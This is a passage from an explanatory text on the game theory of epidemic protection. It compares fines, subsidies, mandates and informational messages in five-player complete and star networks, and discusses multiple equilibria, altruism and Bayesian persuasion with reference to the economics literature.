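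The ministry could instead pay people to protect. With a subsidy of s points, a protector gets 55 + s and an unprotected player gets 100 − 100p, so players protect when p ≥ 0.45 − s/100. A subsidy therefore creates the same incentive as a fine of equal size. An order to protect, backed by a penalty of that size, also creates the same incentive for the people it covers. The policies differ in who bears the cost, as the complete network at α = 15% shows.

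| Policy | Each protector gets | Each unprotected player gets | Public budget | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (nobody protects) | – | 62.5 | 0 | 312.3 |
| Fine of 15 | 55 | 58.2 | +45 | 329.7 |
| Subsidy of 15 | 70 | 73.2 | −30 | 329.7 |
| Mandate for two named players | 55 | 73.2 | 0 | 329.7 |
| Mandate for everyone | 55 | – | 0 | 275.0 |

All five players are worse off with the fine than without a policy. The group's gain comes entirely from the 45 points that the ministry collects, so the players benefit only if the ministry spends the money on them.

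Returning the revenue in equal shares would weaken the fine. Each player would get back a fifth of their own payment, so a fine of 15 would effectively be 12, and only one player would protect. The ministry can avoid this by dividing each player's fine among the other four. Protectors would then end up with 66.3 points and unprotected players with 65.7, so everyone would gain. In a large population, equal shares would barely weaken the fine, because people would get back almost none of their own payment. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) constructs a more elaborate scheme for security games, in which users invest in protection that also benefits others. Its taxes depend on those external benefits, always lead to the optimum and balance the budget.

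Ignoring the cost of funding it, a subsidy makes every player better off, which should make it more popular than a fine, but it also pays people who would have protected anyway. At α = 65%, three players protect without encouragement, so a 15-point subsidy would pay out 60 points to add a fourth protector, for a gain of one point. The fine would have the same effect on behaviour and collect 15 points from one person. *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* adds that the ideal subsidy can be exorbitant when vaccine makers have market power.

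Requiring everybody to protect gives the lowest total in the table, below even the total with no policy. Any player can secure 55 points by protecting, whatever the others do, so nobody gets less than 55 in equilibrium, and a universal mandate gives everyone exactly 55. *Externalities and compulsary vaccinations* (Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator, 1991) also finds, for a very general class of vaccination models, that free choice is strictly better than compelling everyone, though it still falls short of the optimum, and that taxes and subsidies can close the gap. The five-player argument assumes that protection blocks all transmission. With a leaky vaccine, Ana's payoff from protecting would depend on what Ben does.

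A mandate for exactly the right number of people achieves the same total as the fine, but the ministry has to choose who they are. The choice doesn't affect the total when everyone gives up the same amount by protecting. Suppose instead that the five players would give up 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 points, with α at 65%. The total is highest, at 314, when the first three protect. With a fine of 15 points, this is the only equilibrium. With no fine, three players still protect, but the player who would give up the least might not be one of them, and the total could be as low as 299. A mandate for everyone gives 275. The ministry can use the fine without knowing which player gives up which amount.

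Baumol and Oates make the same case for pollution taxes, under which the factories that can cut pollution most cheaply cut it the most. They cite a study of water quality in which a uniform tax would have met the target at about half the cost of direct controls.

The blog post *Vaccination* (2008) uses this kind of reasoning against the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who had defended compulsory vaccination as the only way to overcome the collective action problem. The post argues that making refusal expensive is another way, and questions why people should be denied the right to opt out if $1,000 more than covers the public health costs of one unvaccinated person. This argument depends on the price covering those costs. As the harm column shows, the cost of one more unprotected person depends on how many others are unprotected, so a price that covers it today may be far too low after many people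 have paid to opt out.

### What the fine-setter has to know

To calculate a fixed fine, the ministry needs to know who is in contact with whom, how contagious the disease is, how well protection works, what people give up to protect themselves and how much they value staying healthy. It also has to convert points into money. For example, if staying healthy is worth $10,000 to a player, then protection costs $3,500 and the fine used in the experiments is $1,500.

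Errors in c, the points a player gives up to protect, are the simplest to trace because raising c by one point raises both ends of the correct range of fines by one point. At α = 65%, the range runs from c − 23 to c − 10, so a fine of 15 is correct for any c from just over 25 up to 36, where a fourth protector stops being worthwhile. At α = 15%, a fine of 15 is correct only if c is between about 31.8 and 35.8. If the ministry believes c is 35 at this lower α and it is really 31, the correct range is 9.5 to 14.2 points. A fine of 15 then produces three protectors instead of two, and the group loses about 7 points.

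Errors in α have less regular effects, because α changes both the players' risks and the best number of protectors. With c at 35, a fine of 15 produces the best number in the complete network when α is between 15% and 21%, between about 25% and 50%, and above about 62%. Between these ranges it produces one protector too many, which never leaves the group more than 5 points worse off. A ministry that knows little about α would therefore still do reasonably well here with a fine of 15, although this is partly luck. A fine of 24 would also produce the best number at α = 65%, but at α = 15% it would leave the group worse off than no fine.

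An advantage of the charge that varies with the harm is that the ministry needs to know only the harm to set it. The figures in the harm column depend on α, the network and the value of health, but not on c. The players know their own costs and can weigh them against the charge when deciding whether to protect themselves.

Baumol and Oates doubted that regulators could usually measure even the harm. They proposed choosing a target on other grounds, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide in city air, and raising the tax until polluters met it. In the five-player game, the ministry could similarly aim for two protectors and raise the fine from zero. The first player would protect once the fine reached 7.5 points and the second at 13.5, and the ministry could stop there without estimating c or α. But it would not know whether two was the right target. Baumol and Oates admitted that such targets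 are somewhat arbitrary, and recommended the method only where the harm is clearly large and feasible reductions would clearly lower it. They thought the gain might not justify the cost of administering the tax where the benefits are nearly flat, as they are in the complete network at α = 65%.

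## Checking whether the fine produces too much protection

A fine overshoots when it leads to more protection than is best for the group. This can happen because the fine is too large, but a fine that suits one network can also overshoot in another by sustaining a poor outcome that would not otherwise last. If people already protect themselves enough, a fine will either change nothing or make things worse.

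### Fines that are too large

In the complete network, a fine of 25 points or more makes all five players protect, and the group's total falls to 275 points. Without a fine, the group would have had 299 points at α = 65% and 312 at α = 15%. The loss is larger in the star network, where the hub's protection alone is enough to stop the disease from spreading. A fine above 25 points makes the four outer players give up 35 points each for very little benefit, and at α = 65% the total drops from 375 to 275.

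Once everyone protects, nobody pays the fine, so raising it further does no more damage. The mistake is hard to notice because the health ministry sees full compliance and fewer cases. In the complete network at α = 65%, expected infections fall from 0.96 without a fine to 0.50 when all five protect. A ministry that counted only infections would think the policy a success, and would see the loss only if it also counted the burden of distancing.

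A fine can produce too much protection and still leave the group better off than no fine would. At α = 15%, a fine of 20 points makes three players in the complete network protect when two would be best. The group's total is then 319 points, about 11 below the optimum but 7 above the total with no fine. The group does worse than with no fine only when the fine reaches 22 points and a fourth player protects.

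### A second equilibrium in the star network

At α = 65%, the hub of the star network protects without any fine, which is the social optimum. Barak and colleagues chose their 15-point fine to correct the complete network, and expected that in the star it would either have no effect or cause over-provision. Either can happen, because the star has two equilibria under the fine. The next table shows the equilibrium check for each player, with the fine already deducted.

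| Who protects | Player | Points if protecting | Points if not protecting | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the hub | Hub | 55 | 28 − 15 = 13 | Protect |
| Only the hub | Each outer player | 55 | 80 − 15 = 65 | Don't protect |
| Only the four outer players | Hub | 55 | 80 − 15 = 65 | Don't protect |
| Only the four outer players | Each outer player | 55 | 67 − 15 = 52 | Protect |

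In both cases, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. With fines counted as transfers, the group gets 375 points (55 + 4 × 80) when only the hub protects and 300 points (4 × 55 + 80) when only the outer players do.

The second outcome is stable only because of the fine. If Ana is an outer player and the hub is unprotected, she can fall ill in two ways when she stops protecting. She is patient zero with probability 0.20, or she catches the disease from the hub with probability 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13. Her total risk is 33%, which leaves her with 67 points before any fine. Without the fine, she would stop protecting and the outcome would no longer be stable. With the fine, stopping would leave her with only 52 points, so she continues to protect. The hub pays the fine and is still 10 points better off than if it protected.

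Here too, the number of infections is a poor guide to which outcome is better. The worse outcome, in which the four outer players protect, has 0.6 expected infections, compared with 0.9 when only the hub protects.

A smaller fine doesn't solve the problem. At α = 65%, any fine from about 3.6 to 12 points supports an equilibrium in which three outer players protect and the hub and the fourth outer player do not, for a total of 299. From 12 to just under 25 points, the fine supports the equilibrium with four outer protectors. This is also the range that corrects the complete network at this α, because in both networks the fine has to stop someone from becoming the second of two unprotected players in contact with each other, who would face a risk of 33%. A ministry that sets one rate for everybody therefore can't correct complete networks at α = 65% without making the bad equilibrium possible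 in star networks.

The next table lists the equilibria of the star network under different fines.

| Fine | Star network, α = 15% | Star network, α = 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nobody protects (370.6) | Hub (375) |
| 4 points for everyone | Nobody protects (370.6) | Hub (375) or three outer players (299) |
| 15 points for everyone | Hub (375) | Hub (375) or four outer players (300) |
| 24 points for everyone | Hub (375) or four outer players (300) | Hub (375) or four outer players (300) |
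| 30 points for everyone | All five (275) | All five (275) |
| 15 points for the hub only | Hub (375) | Hub (375) |

For the milder disease (α = 15%), a uniform fine between 13 and about 21.5 points makes the optimum the only equilibrium. For the more contagious one (α = 65%), only fines below about 3.6 points rule out a bad equilibrium, and these bring no benefit because the hub already protects without a fine. Any uniform fine large enough to help with the milder disease therefore allows a bad equilibrium for the more contagious one.

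### Fining only the hub

If the ministry fines the hub 15 points for going unprotected but does not fine the outer players, the outcome with four outer protectors is no longer an equilibrium at α = 65%. Ana can stop protecting without being fined, which raises her payoff from 55 points to 67. Once she stops, the hub's risk rises from 20% to 33% and its payoff without protection falls to 67 − 15 = 52, so it protects. The other outer players then cannot be infected through the hub, so they stop protecting too. Only the efficient equilibrium remains, and nobody pays a fine.

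At α = 15%, this fine must be at least 13 points to make the hub protect. At either α, a fine of 1,500 points would have the same result as one of 15, because fining the hub can never make the outer players protect. The ministry could cause too much protection only by fining the hub when α is below about 13%, where it is best for nobody to protect.

A fine on the hub can also remove a bad equilibrium that exists without any policy. At α = 80%, three outer players may protect while the hub does not, for a total of 293 points. The hub's risk in that outcome is 36%, so a fine of 9 points is enough to make it protect, which raises the total to 375. A uniform fine of 9 points is less reliable, because the fourth outer player faces the same 36% risk and so has the same reason to protect. The group reaches the optimum if the hub changes first, but if the outer player does, all four outer players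 protect, the hub does not, and the total is only 300.

Charging each player for the exact harm they do works well in the complete network but fails here. Suppose the four outer players protect at α = 65%. The hub has no unprotected contacts, so it harms nobody and pays nothing. If Ana stopped protecting, she would raise the hub's risk by 13 percentage points, so she would pay 13 points and end up with 54 instead of 55. Nobody changes, and the group stays at 300 points. Each charge correctly measures the harm from one player's choice given what the others are doing, but moving from there to the optimum requires several players to change at once.

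Fining only the hub requires the ministry to know which player is the hub, whereas a uniform fine does not. Picking the wrong player isn't necessarily harmful, though. If the ministry fined an outer player 15 points instead, nobody's behaviour would change at either α. The hub may object that it alone faces a fine, and that it has 55 points in the efficient equilibrium while everyone else has 80. A subsidy of the same size would give the hub the same incentive and narrow the difference.

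Larger networks may have no single hub. The 2016 version of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues ranks people by their gatekeeping centrality. A person is a gatekeeper between two others if an infection can't travel from one to the other without passing through that person, and gatekeeping centrality measures how often someone holds this position. When protection is so expensive that everyone buys only a little, protection falls furthest short of the optimum among the people with the highest gatekeeping centrality.

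Self-interested people respond instead to how well gatekeepers shield them from everyone else, so the two rankings can differ. A uniform fine does not account for differences in how far each person's self-interested protection falls below the best level. For a five-player star in which every contact between susceptible people transmits the disease, the paper's first-order formulas give a best level of about 4.2 times the self-interested level for the hub and 1.8 times for an outer player.

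### When there was no shortfall to correct

In the star network at α = 65%, the equilibrium is already optimal, so a fine cannot improve the outcome, and in the worst case a 15-point fine causes a loss of 75 points. The loss is smaller in the complete network at α = 55%, where a 15-point fine adds an unnecessary fourth protector and lowers the total from 303 to 300.

Protection can help other people without there being too little of it, as in the model without recovery in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*. In that model, the risk to healthy people keeps rising until the vaccine arrives, so they carry on as normal at first and then isolate completely until the end.

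They start isolating when a little more exposure would cost as much as a little more isolation. Let I be the share of the population infected, x the time left until the vaccine, and 1/m the cost of isolating completely for one unit of time, where catching the disease costs 1. The moment to start is when

I × (1 − x/m) = 1/m

The left side is the risk of infection per unit of time multiplied by the loss from being infected. That loss is less than 1 because infected people no longer have any reason to isolate, so they save the remaining cost, x/m.

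In one of the paper's examples, 2% of people are infected at the start, the vaccine is six units of time away and m is 6. In this case, people isolate for the last 2.87 units before the vaccine, which is also what a planner would choose for the whole population. If an infection counts as a loss of 1, the paper's formulas give someone healthy at the start an expected loss of 0.64, compared with 0.89 if nobody ever isolated. If a heavy fine made everyone isolate from the start, six units of isolation at 1/6 each would raise the expected loss to 1, leaving people worse off than if nobody had isolated.

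The model has no free-riding because other people's isolation helps only those who are still exposed. If everyone starts isolating a little earlier, each person gains only from their own isolation, since it already protects them completely. A person thinking only of themselves therefore takes the whole gain into account. In the five-player game, protected players also get no benefit when someone else protects, but the optimum usually leaves some players unprotected, and they do benefit.

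This result depends on assuming that people know whether they are infected, the end date is fixed, costs do not change over time, and risk falls linearly with spending on distancing until it reaches zero. The comparison with the social optimum covers only plans in which people wait, then isolate until the end. If isolation let some infections through, other people's earlier isolation would help even those who were isolating, and the external benefit would return.

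According to the paper, no familiar epidemic matches the model exactly. HIV is permanent, but it has no vaccine to end the epidemic, and many people don't know they have it. The argument relies on a risk that only rises, but people recover from measles and mumps, so the risk eventually falls. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a real epidemic without free-riding, but it does show that an external benefit alone doesn't prove that people will protect themselves too little.

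Acemoglu and colleagues show that a self-interested person never protects more than is best for the group, as long as everyone else's choices stay fixed. People can protect too much when they react to one another protecting too little.

The paper rules out too much protection when everyone has the same position and behaves the same way. It also rules it out when costs rise so steeply that everyone chooses only a little protection, because people then ignore a sizeable benefit to others and their reactions to one another are too small to offset it. Neither result covers people in different positions who choose between full protection and none, as players in the star network do.

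Like Cerdeiro and colleagues, the paper finds that people may protect too much when an attacker chooses the target. This finding may not apply to epidemics, because a disease doesn't choose its targets.

### Whether a better schedule of charges would help

The star network has only five players, and its trouble comes from their different positions. The bad equilibria that Babaioff and colleagues warn about can arise in a huge population where nobody's position is special. In their model, applied to an epidemic, l(q) is the harm to each member of the population when a share q go unprotected. The person at position x in the population, ranked from the most to the least reluctant to protect, loses d(x) by protecting. The social cost is the harm plus everything that protected people give up:

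SC(q) = l(q) + ∫ d(x) dx, taken from q to 1

Whether the Pigouvian charge, l′(q), is safe depends on how it changes as q rises.

Suppose that each of the first 2% of people to go unprotected does 100 points of harm, spread over the whole population, and each person after them does 1 point. This might happen if a few unprotected people are enough to spread a disease widely. Anyone who protects loses 50 points. If everybody goes unprotected, the social cost is 100 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98, or about 3 points per person, which is the optimum. The charge is then 1 point, and nobody would give up 50 points to avoid it. But if everybody protects, the first person to stop would be charged 100 points, so nobody stops. This is also an equilibrium, and its social cost is 50 points per person, about 17 times the optimum.

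Without the fine, everyone would have gone unprotected, which is the optimal outcome. A steeper drop in the harm would make the multiple even larger, and it has no upper limit.

A different charge can reduce the danger but not remove it. Let H be the ratio of the highest value of l′(q) to the lowest, which is 100 in this example. Babaioff and colleagues prove that if the flat charge is the geometric mean of those two values, here √(100 × 1) = 10 points, the social cost of every equilibrium is at most √H times the optimum, or 10 times in this case. With the Pigouvian charge, the worst case grows in proportion to H. In the example, the 10-point charge leaves everyone unprotected, which is the optimal outcome.

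But the flat charge is sometimes far too low. Suppose 2% of people would give up slightly more than 10 points by protecting and everyone else would give up nothing. The 2% pay the flat charge instead of protecting, and each does 100 points of harm, so the social cost is about ten times what it would be if they protected. The Pigouvian charge would have led them to protect.

No other schedule has a better guarantee than √H for every pattern of harm. The proof has two cases, depending on what the schedule charges when 1% of people are unprotected. If the charge is 10 points or more, a population in which everyone would give up exactly that amount by protecting can get stuck with 99% protected, when it would be far better for everyone to go out. If the charge is less than 10 points, there can be a population in which only slightly more than 1% of people mind protecting, and they mind just enough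 to pay the charge. They can then settle at 1% unprotected, doing much more harm than their freedom is worth to them. Since H can be any size, no schedule can limit the loss in all cases.

The theorem assumes that whoever sets the charge knows the harm but not how much people mind protecting. According to the paper, the problem becomes trivial if how much they mind is known and doesn't change. In the five-player game, the ministry knows that a player loses 35 points by protecting, so it can check every equilibrium in advance. The theorem also applies only to charges that treat everyone alike, so it does not rule out a fine on the hub.

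Equilibria can also stay close to optimal when marginal harm rises almost steadily. If marginal harm is always at or up to 20% above some steadily rising curve, a charge that follows the curve keeps the social cost of every equilibrium within 20% of the optimum.

### Whether people would settle on the better equilibrium

One possible defence of the fine is that a bad equilibrium can exist without people ever reaching it. Babaioff and colleagues recommend against the Pigouvian charge on worst-case grounds only if the planner can't influence which equilibrium people reach. But they also show that people may reach the bad one simply by repeatedly switching to their best response.

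The reply is partly convincing for the star network at α = 65%. Before the fine, the hub protects and the others do not. These choices are still everyone's best responses after the ministry introduces a 15-point fine, so a group that has already settled on them has no reason to change. Going unprotected would also be a considerable risk for the hub, because it can expect to gain only if each outer player is more than about 81% likely to protect.

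In a new outbreak, there may be no settled behaviour yet. Suppose nobody protects at first and the players then adjust one at a time, in random order. Any outer player who moves before the hub protects, because the hub is still unprotected. If the hub moves while at least one outer player is unprotected, it protects too, and the others can stop. If the hub moves last, which happens one time in five, all its contacts are already protected, so it does not protect and the group is stuck at 300 points.

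The players also prefer different equilibria. After the fine, the hub has 55 points in the efficient equilibrium and 65 in the other, while for each outer player these payoffs are reversed. The hub would therefore gain if it could convince the others that it would never protect. Players in the experiments couldn't coordinate by watching one another, because Gallo and colleagues moved them to new positions every round and never told them what the others in their group had chosen.

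Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much the fine could improve protection. If equal numbers of complete and star networks at α = 65% are all subject to a 15-point fine, each complete network gains 1 point, while each star network gains nothing and loses 75 points if it reaches the bad equilibrium. The fine therefore does more good than harm only if fewer than one star network in 75 reaches that equilibrium, and the defender would need to be very sure of how people behave. At α = 15%, the same fine gains about 17 points in the complete network and 4 in the star, and neither network has a bad equilibrium.

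### What to check before setting a fine

1. Solve the game with no fine. If the equilibrium is already the optimum, a fine has nothing to add.
2. Solve it again with the fine in every kind of network where the fine will apply, and look for all the equilibria, including those in which the wrong people protect.
3. Compare the worst equilibrium under the fine with the outcome under no fine, using total payoffs and not infections.
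4. If a bad equilibrium remains, see whether fining only the people who connect the others removes it.
5. Repeat the calculation for other plausible values of α and of the cost of protecting, since a fine that is safe for one disease may not be safe for another.

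## Judging whether a message can change a self-interested choice

A self-interested player like Ana ignores a message about harm to others, so Gallo and colleagues predicted that their video would change nobody's decision. This prediction depends on several assumptions, and dropping them one at a time shows which kinds of message could work.

### Why a message about harm leaves the choice unchanged

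If p is a player's risk of infection without protection, then in the five-player game without a fine:

Gain from protecting = 100p − 45

1. A self-interested player protects when this gain is positive.
2. The gain depends on the 35 points the player gives up and on the player's own risk, which in turn depends on α, the network and what the others do. It doesn't depend on the harm the player does to others, so learning about that harm leaves it unchanged.
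3. The same is true of everyone else, so nobody has a reason to expect the others to change. The value of p therefore stays the same, and so do the equilibria.

Suppose Ben is one of the two unprotected players in the complete network at α = 65%. He learns from the video about the 13 points of harm he does to the other unprotected player, but protecting himself would still leave him 12 points worse off, so he stays unprotected.

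The third step is easy to overlook. A message about harm can reduce protection if self-interested people overestimate its effect on everyone else. Suppose Ana is one of the three protectors and expects the video to win Ben over. She would then face a risk of only 33% without protection, so she stops protecting. If Ben ignores the video, only two players are protecting, and the group's total falls from 299 points to 254.

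The prediction that a message will have no effect requires players to care only about their own payoffs, know their own costs and risks, and correctly anticipate what others will do.

### News about a player's own risk

Players who are wrong about α are also wrong about p, and correcting them can change what they do. The next table shows two corrections in the complete network, assuming all five players share the same mistaken belief and then accept the true figure.

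| True α | Believed α | Protectors before the correction | Protectors after | Group total before | Group total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 40% | 2 | 3 | 254.3 | 299.0 |
| 15% | 30% | 2 | 0 | 329.7 | 312.3 |

The group gains 45 points from the first correction, far more than any fine could add at α = 65% once the players know the odds. It loses 17 points from the second. Having two protectors is best for the group at α = 15%, and the players had reached that number only because they overestimated their own danger. Accurate information about their own risk helps people look after themselves, but whether it also helps the group depends on whether they had underestimated or overestimated that risk.

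Changing beliefs about α alone cannot persuade a fourth player to protect. With three others protecting, a player's risk is 20% + 20% × α, which is only 40% even if infection is certain on contact, below the 45% threshold. Believing only that protection never fails isn't enough either, because at α = 65% protecting would be worth 33 points to the fourth player, less than the 35 points given up. The fourth player would need to believe both that protection is perfect and that α is at least 75%.

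News about how bad the illness is could be enough to change a self-interested choice. The fourth protector lowers their own risk by 23 percentage points, so protecting is in their interest if staying healthy is worth at least 35/0.23, or about 152 points, instead of 100. In a real campaign, a film about a grandmother in intensive care may be about harm to others, but viewers also learn from it what the disease could do to them. If they then keep their distance, they may be doing so out of self-interest.

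Telling players their positions can be worth even more. In the star network at α = 65%, it gains the group about 66 points.

Marin-Lopez, Jimenez-Gomez and Abellán-Perpiñán (2022), in *Behavioral Economics in the Epidemiology of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, built belief correction into a model of a whole epidemic. People there may underestimate both the chance of a severe pandemic and how well protective measures work. Someone who might still catch the disease protects when

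c < S + P × D × (drop in perceived risk of infection)

Here c is the person's cost, S is the social reward or embarrassment from protecting, P is the believed probability of a severe pandemic and D is the loss from falling ill. Harm to others is absent from this rule too. It enters only for people who know they are infected, as an extra "moral" payoff from protecting.

In the simulations, correcting beliefs about how well protection works had very little effect on the epidemic. The paper attributes this to timing. Early on, cases are so few that even a well-informed person has little to fear, and by the time the danger is obvious the epidemic has too much momentum. That is plausible, but the chosen numbers also make a small effect almost inevitable. With P and D both at 0.5, protection is worth at most 0.13 to a healthy person, even if everybody else is infectious, while costs vary across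 people with a standard deviation of 1. Persuading everyone that a mask they thought useless is 80% effective could change the choices of at most about 5% of the population. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that correcting beliefs fails when people have more at stake.

### News about what other people are doing

A player's risk also depends on who else takes protective measures, so information about other people's choices can matter even to a player who does not care about their welfare.

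Information about who will protect is most useful when there are several equilibria. In the complete network at α = 65%, for example, players who choose at random can expect a total of 275 points. Suppose the health ministry announces that Ana, Ben and Cleo will protect. If everyone believes the announcement, each player's best response is to follow it, and the total rises to 299. The three protectors get 55 points each, no less than they could expect when choosing at random, and the other two get 67 each.

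In the star network with α = 65% and a 15-point fine, announcing that the hub is protecting would be enough to produce the good equilibrium, provided the outer players believe it. Self-interested players respond to the message even though it doesn't change their payoffs.

In this game, the popular message that most people are already doing their part discourages protection. Suppose Ana thinks that two of the others protect. She then estimates her risk without protection at 52%, so she protects too. If she reads on a poster that three do, her estimate falls to 33% and she stops. The choices are strategic substitutes, so each person has less reason to protect when she believes that more of the others do.

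A taste for conformity could reverse this. In the model by Marin-Lopez and colleagues, the social payoff S depends on how many people protect. It may be negative early in an epidemic, when people laugh at the first mask-wearers, and positive later. News that protection is widespread then makes free-riding more attractive, but it also makes it less attractive to stand out by not protecting. To predict how the message will change behaviour, the model's user has to know which effect is larger.

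### Players who care about others

Now suppose that players give other people's payoffs a weight of λ, where 0 means complete self-interest and 1 means that a point for somebody else counts as much as a point for oneself. If E is the external benefit of protecting, a player protects when 100p − 45 + λE is at least zero, or:

p ≥ 0.45 − λE/100

Concern for others therefore lowers the threshold just as a fine of λE would, and a message can raise λE in two ways. It can correct E for people who already care about others but had underestimated the harm, or it can make the harm more vivid, which may raise λ. If λ is zero, correcting E has no effect. *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model* (2026) includes a perceived penalty for putting others at risk, which lowers the payoff of infected people who don't distance, just as a fine would.

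The next table gives the smallest λ that makes each missing protector willing to protect.

| Network and α | Missing protector | Points the player loses | Points the others gain | Smallest λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, 15% | First | 7.5 | 24.1 | 0.31 |
| Complete, 15% | Second | 13.5 | 14.3 | 0.95 |
| Complete, 65% | Fourth | 12 | 13 | 12/13, about 0.92 |
| Star, 15% | The hub | 13 | 17.4 | 0.75 |

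At α = 65%, one kind-hearted player isn't enough to raise the number of protectors from three to four. If Ben alone has a λ of 1, he becomes one of the three protectors, and a self-interested player who would have protected free-rides on him. An equilibrium with four protectors requires all four to have a λ of at least 12/13, because each would gain 12 points by stopping. The message would have to make four of the five players care about others almost as much as about themselves, for a total gain of one point.

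A message has much better prospects at α = 15%. A single player with a λ of 0.31 becomes the first protector, which recovers 16.6 of the 17.4 points lost to self-interest. A message that moderately moves one person in five would therefore do nearly as much good as a correct fine, without the need to collect payments.

Concern for others has one clear advantage over a fixed fine, because its effect shrinks as the remaining harm shrinks. At α = 15%, a third protector would give up 18.2 points to bring the others 7.5, so only two players protect themselves even when everyone values others' points as much as their own (λ = 1).

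But altruism can cause the same trouble as a uniform fine in the star network at α = 65%, where self-interest alone leads to the optimum. Suppose every player has a λ of 0.2, and three outer players are protecting while the hub and the fourth outer player are not. If one of the three stopped, she would gain 3.6 points and the two unprotected players would lose 21.5 together. She counts a fifth of their loss, 4.3 points, which is more than her gain, so she keeps protecting. The hub would lose 12 points by protecting and save the unprotected outer player 13, which is not enough at this λ. The group is stuck at 299 points instead of 375, in an equilibrium that exists only because the players care about one another. The same happens at any λ from about 0.17 to 0.92, and above that all four outer players can get stuck protecting instead.

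Gallo and colleagues expect altruistic players to distance at least as much as self-interested ones. Here they do, but the wrong people are distancing. *Altruism, Social Interactions, and the Course of a Pandemic* likewise finds, in a model of a whole epidemic, that some inefficiencies remain even when people are fully altruistic, so policy still has a role.

In the five-player game, players can help others only by not infecting them, but in real life people also benefit each other by meeting. Toxvaerd (2021), in *Contacts, Altruism and Competing Externalities*, separates incidental contacts, such as those between strangers on a bus, from essential ones, which benefit both sides. Self-interested people have too many incidental contacts but too few essential ones, because they ignore how much the other person benefits from their company. More altruism can therefore raise transmission as well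 as lower it. For example, a video that teaches people to think of others may lead them to avoid the bus, which reduces the risk of transmission, or to visit a lonely neighbour, which increases it.

### When a tiny weight is enough

A λ of 12/13 is a lot to expect of people. But *The theory of epidemics with altruism* (Lynch, Schnyder and colleagues, 2026) finds that distancing can be rational for infected people who give each other person's losses a weight of only 1/100,000, which means treating the combined losses of 100,000 other people as equal to their own.

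The model follows a large population through an epidemic. People know when they are infected and choose how much contact to have with others. Infected people gain nothing for themselves by keeping away, so none of them would do so if they put zero weight on others. In the main example, each case infects three others if nobody changes their behaviour, and being ill is five times as bad as isolating completely for the length of the illness. One person in 100,000 is infected at the start, and a vaccine arrives after 100 recovery times, typically one to two years.

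The model has two equilibria. In one, infected people cut their contacts enough to keep the disease from spreading, and healthy people live almost normally. In the other, infected people mostly carry on as usual and healthy people distance moderately to protect themselves, but a large share of the population still catches the disease. The good equilibrium disappears when the weight falls below about 1/100,000, while the bad one persists until the weight exceeds about 0.07. Between these values, either can occur.

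Part of the contrast with the five-player game comes from what people know when they decide. Ana chooses before the disease arrives, so her protection usually spares nobody. Suppose instead that she knows she is infected, and that she would lose 35 points by isolating, with no benefit to her own health. In the complete network at α = 65%, if three others protect, she has a 65% chance of infecting the fourth. A λ of 35/65, or 0.54, is then enough to make her isolate. If nobody else protects, she would infect 3.9 people on average, and a λ of 0.09 is enough.

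Population size accounts for the rest. Ana can infect at most four people, but in a country each case can lead to others. If an outbreak that starts with one person in 100,000 infected eventually reaches most of the population, each early case leads on average to tens of thousands of later ones. If isolating is a fifth as bad as being ill, complete isolation becomes worthwhile for someone with a weight of 1/100,000 once it prevents about 20,000 infections. This rough calculation also suggests why the threshold is lower when fewer people are infected at the start.

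The same reasoning shows why a tiny weight doesn't make people isolate completely. If all other infected people stayed at home, a new case would infect nobody else, so preventing it would avoid only one illness and one period of isolation. In the main example, complete isolation requires a weight of about 0.11. People with weights close to 1/100,000 reduce their contacts only to about a third of normal, and each case then infects roughly one other person.

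Lynch and colleagues give rough upper estimates of the threshold for several diseases: about 1/100,000 for a disease like measles, 1/50,000 for one like chickenpox and 1/250 for one like influenza. For a disease like COVID-19, the estimate is 1/2,500 if no vaccine is coming and 1/100,000 if one will arrive after 100 recovery times.

If these thresholds are even roughly right, lack of concern for others is unlikely to stop infected people from isolating, since most people surely care more than the thresholds require. Two other obstacles look more important. Some people may not know they are infected, and some may be entirely selfish. If each case would otherwise infect three others, the threshold stays tiny only while at least two thirds of infections produce symptoms. Below that share, it is typically larger by several orders of magnitude. Entirely selfish people have much the same effect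 as people without symptoms, because neither group isolates when infected. Tests can make up for missing symptoms, so telling people that they are infected may do more than telling them that infecting others is wrong.

People also have to be in the good equilibrium. If everyone else lets the disease run, one person's isolation mostly postpones infections, so a weakly altruistic person has little reason to isolate. Lynch and colleagues suggest that governments could use taxes or other incentives to move people to the good equilibrium. They also recommend giving accurate information as early as possible, because the threshold is lower if people learn of the disease while few have it. The model assumes that everyone mixes at random and is fully informed, and it leaves out superspreaders, so its exact thresholds are less reliable than the comparison between them and the five-player game.

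### Choosing what to reveal

So far the ministry has told the truth and the players have believed it, but a ministry that knows more than the public could also choose what to reveal. Game theorists call this Bayesian persuasion. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what to announce in each situation, and the receivers, who know the rule, use it to work out what each announcement implies. *Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics with Asymptomatic Infection* (2023) describes the incentive this creates as "informational rather than monetary".

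Suppose α in the complete network is equally likely to be 15% or 65%, and only the ministry finds out which. If the ministry always tells the truth, nobody protects against the mild disease and three players protect against the severe one, for an average total of 305.7 points. If it always stays silent, the players weigh the two possibilities equally and two protect, for an average total of 292 points.

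The ministry can do slightly better than either by warning the public about every severe outbreak and three in every eight mild ones. After a warning, the players infer a probability of 8/11, or 73%, that the disease is severe. That is just enough for three of them to protect, since the third protector requires a probability of at least 72.5%. A mild outbreak with three protectors gives the group 319 points instead of 312, so the average total rises to 306.9.

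The players are not misled on average. They know that some warnings are false and heed them because most are true. The scheme gains about one point over always telling the truth, but that gain would not justify the risk for a real ministry. If the false alarms led people to ignore all announcements, the total would fall to 292, a loss of almost 14 points.

Pathak and Kulkarni apply the same idea to their model of effort on a network, in which people don't know whether infection is high or low. They show that the government can largely ignore the network and look only at how one isolated person's effort changes with their belief about infection. Suppose this person makes 1 unit of effort if certain that infection is low, 4 if certain that it is high, and 3 if the two seem equally likely. Revealing the truth then produces 2.5 units on average and silence produces 3, so a government that wants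 as much effort as possible should say nothing. If the unsure person made only 2 units, it should reveal everything. When effort changes with belief in a less regular way, exaggerating or playing down the infection level some of the time works best.

Exaggeration here means following a known rule under which the government sometimes overstates the danger. A government that always announced the opposite of the truth would reveal the truth, because people would reverse what it told them.

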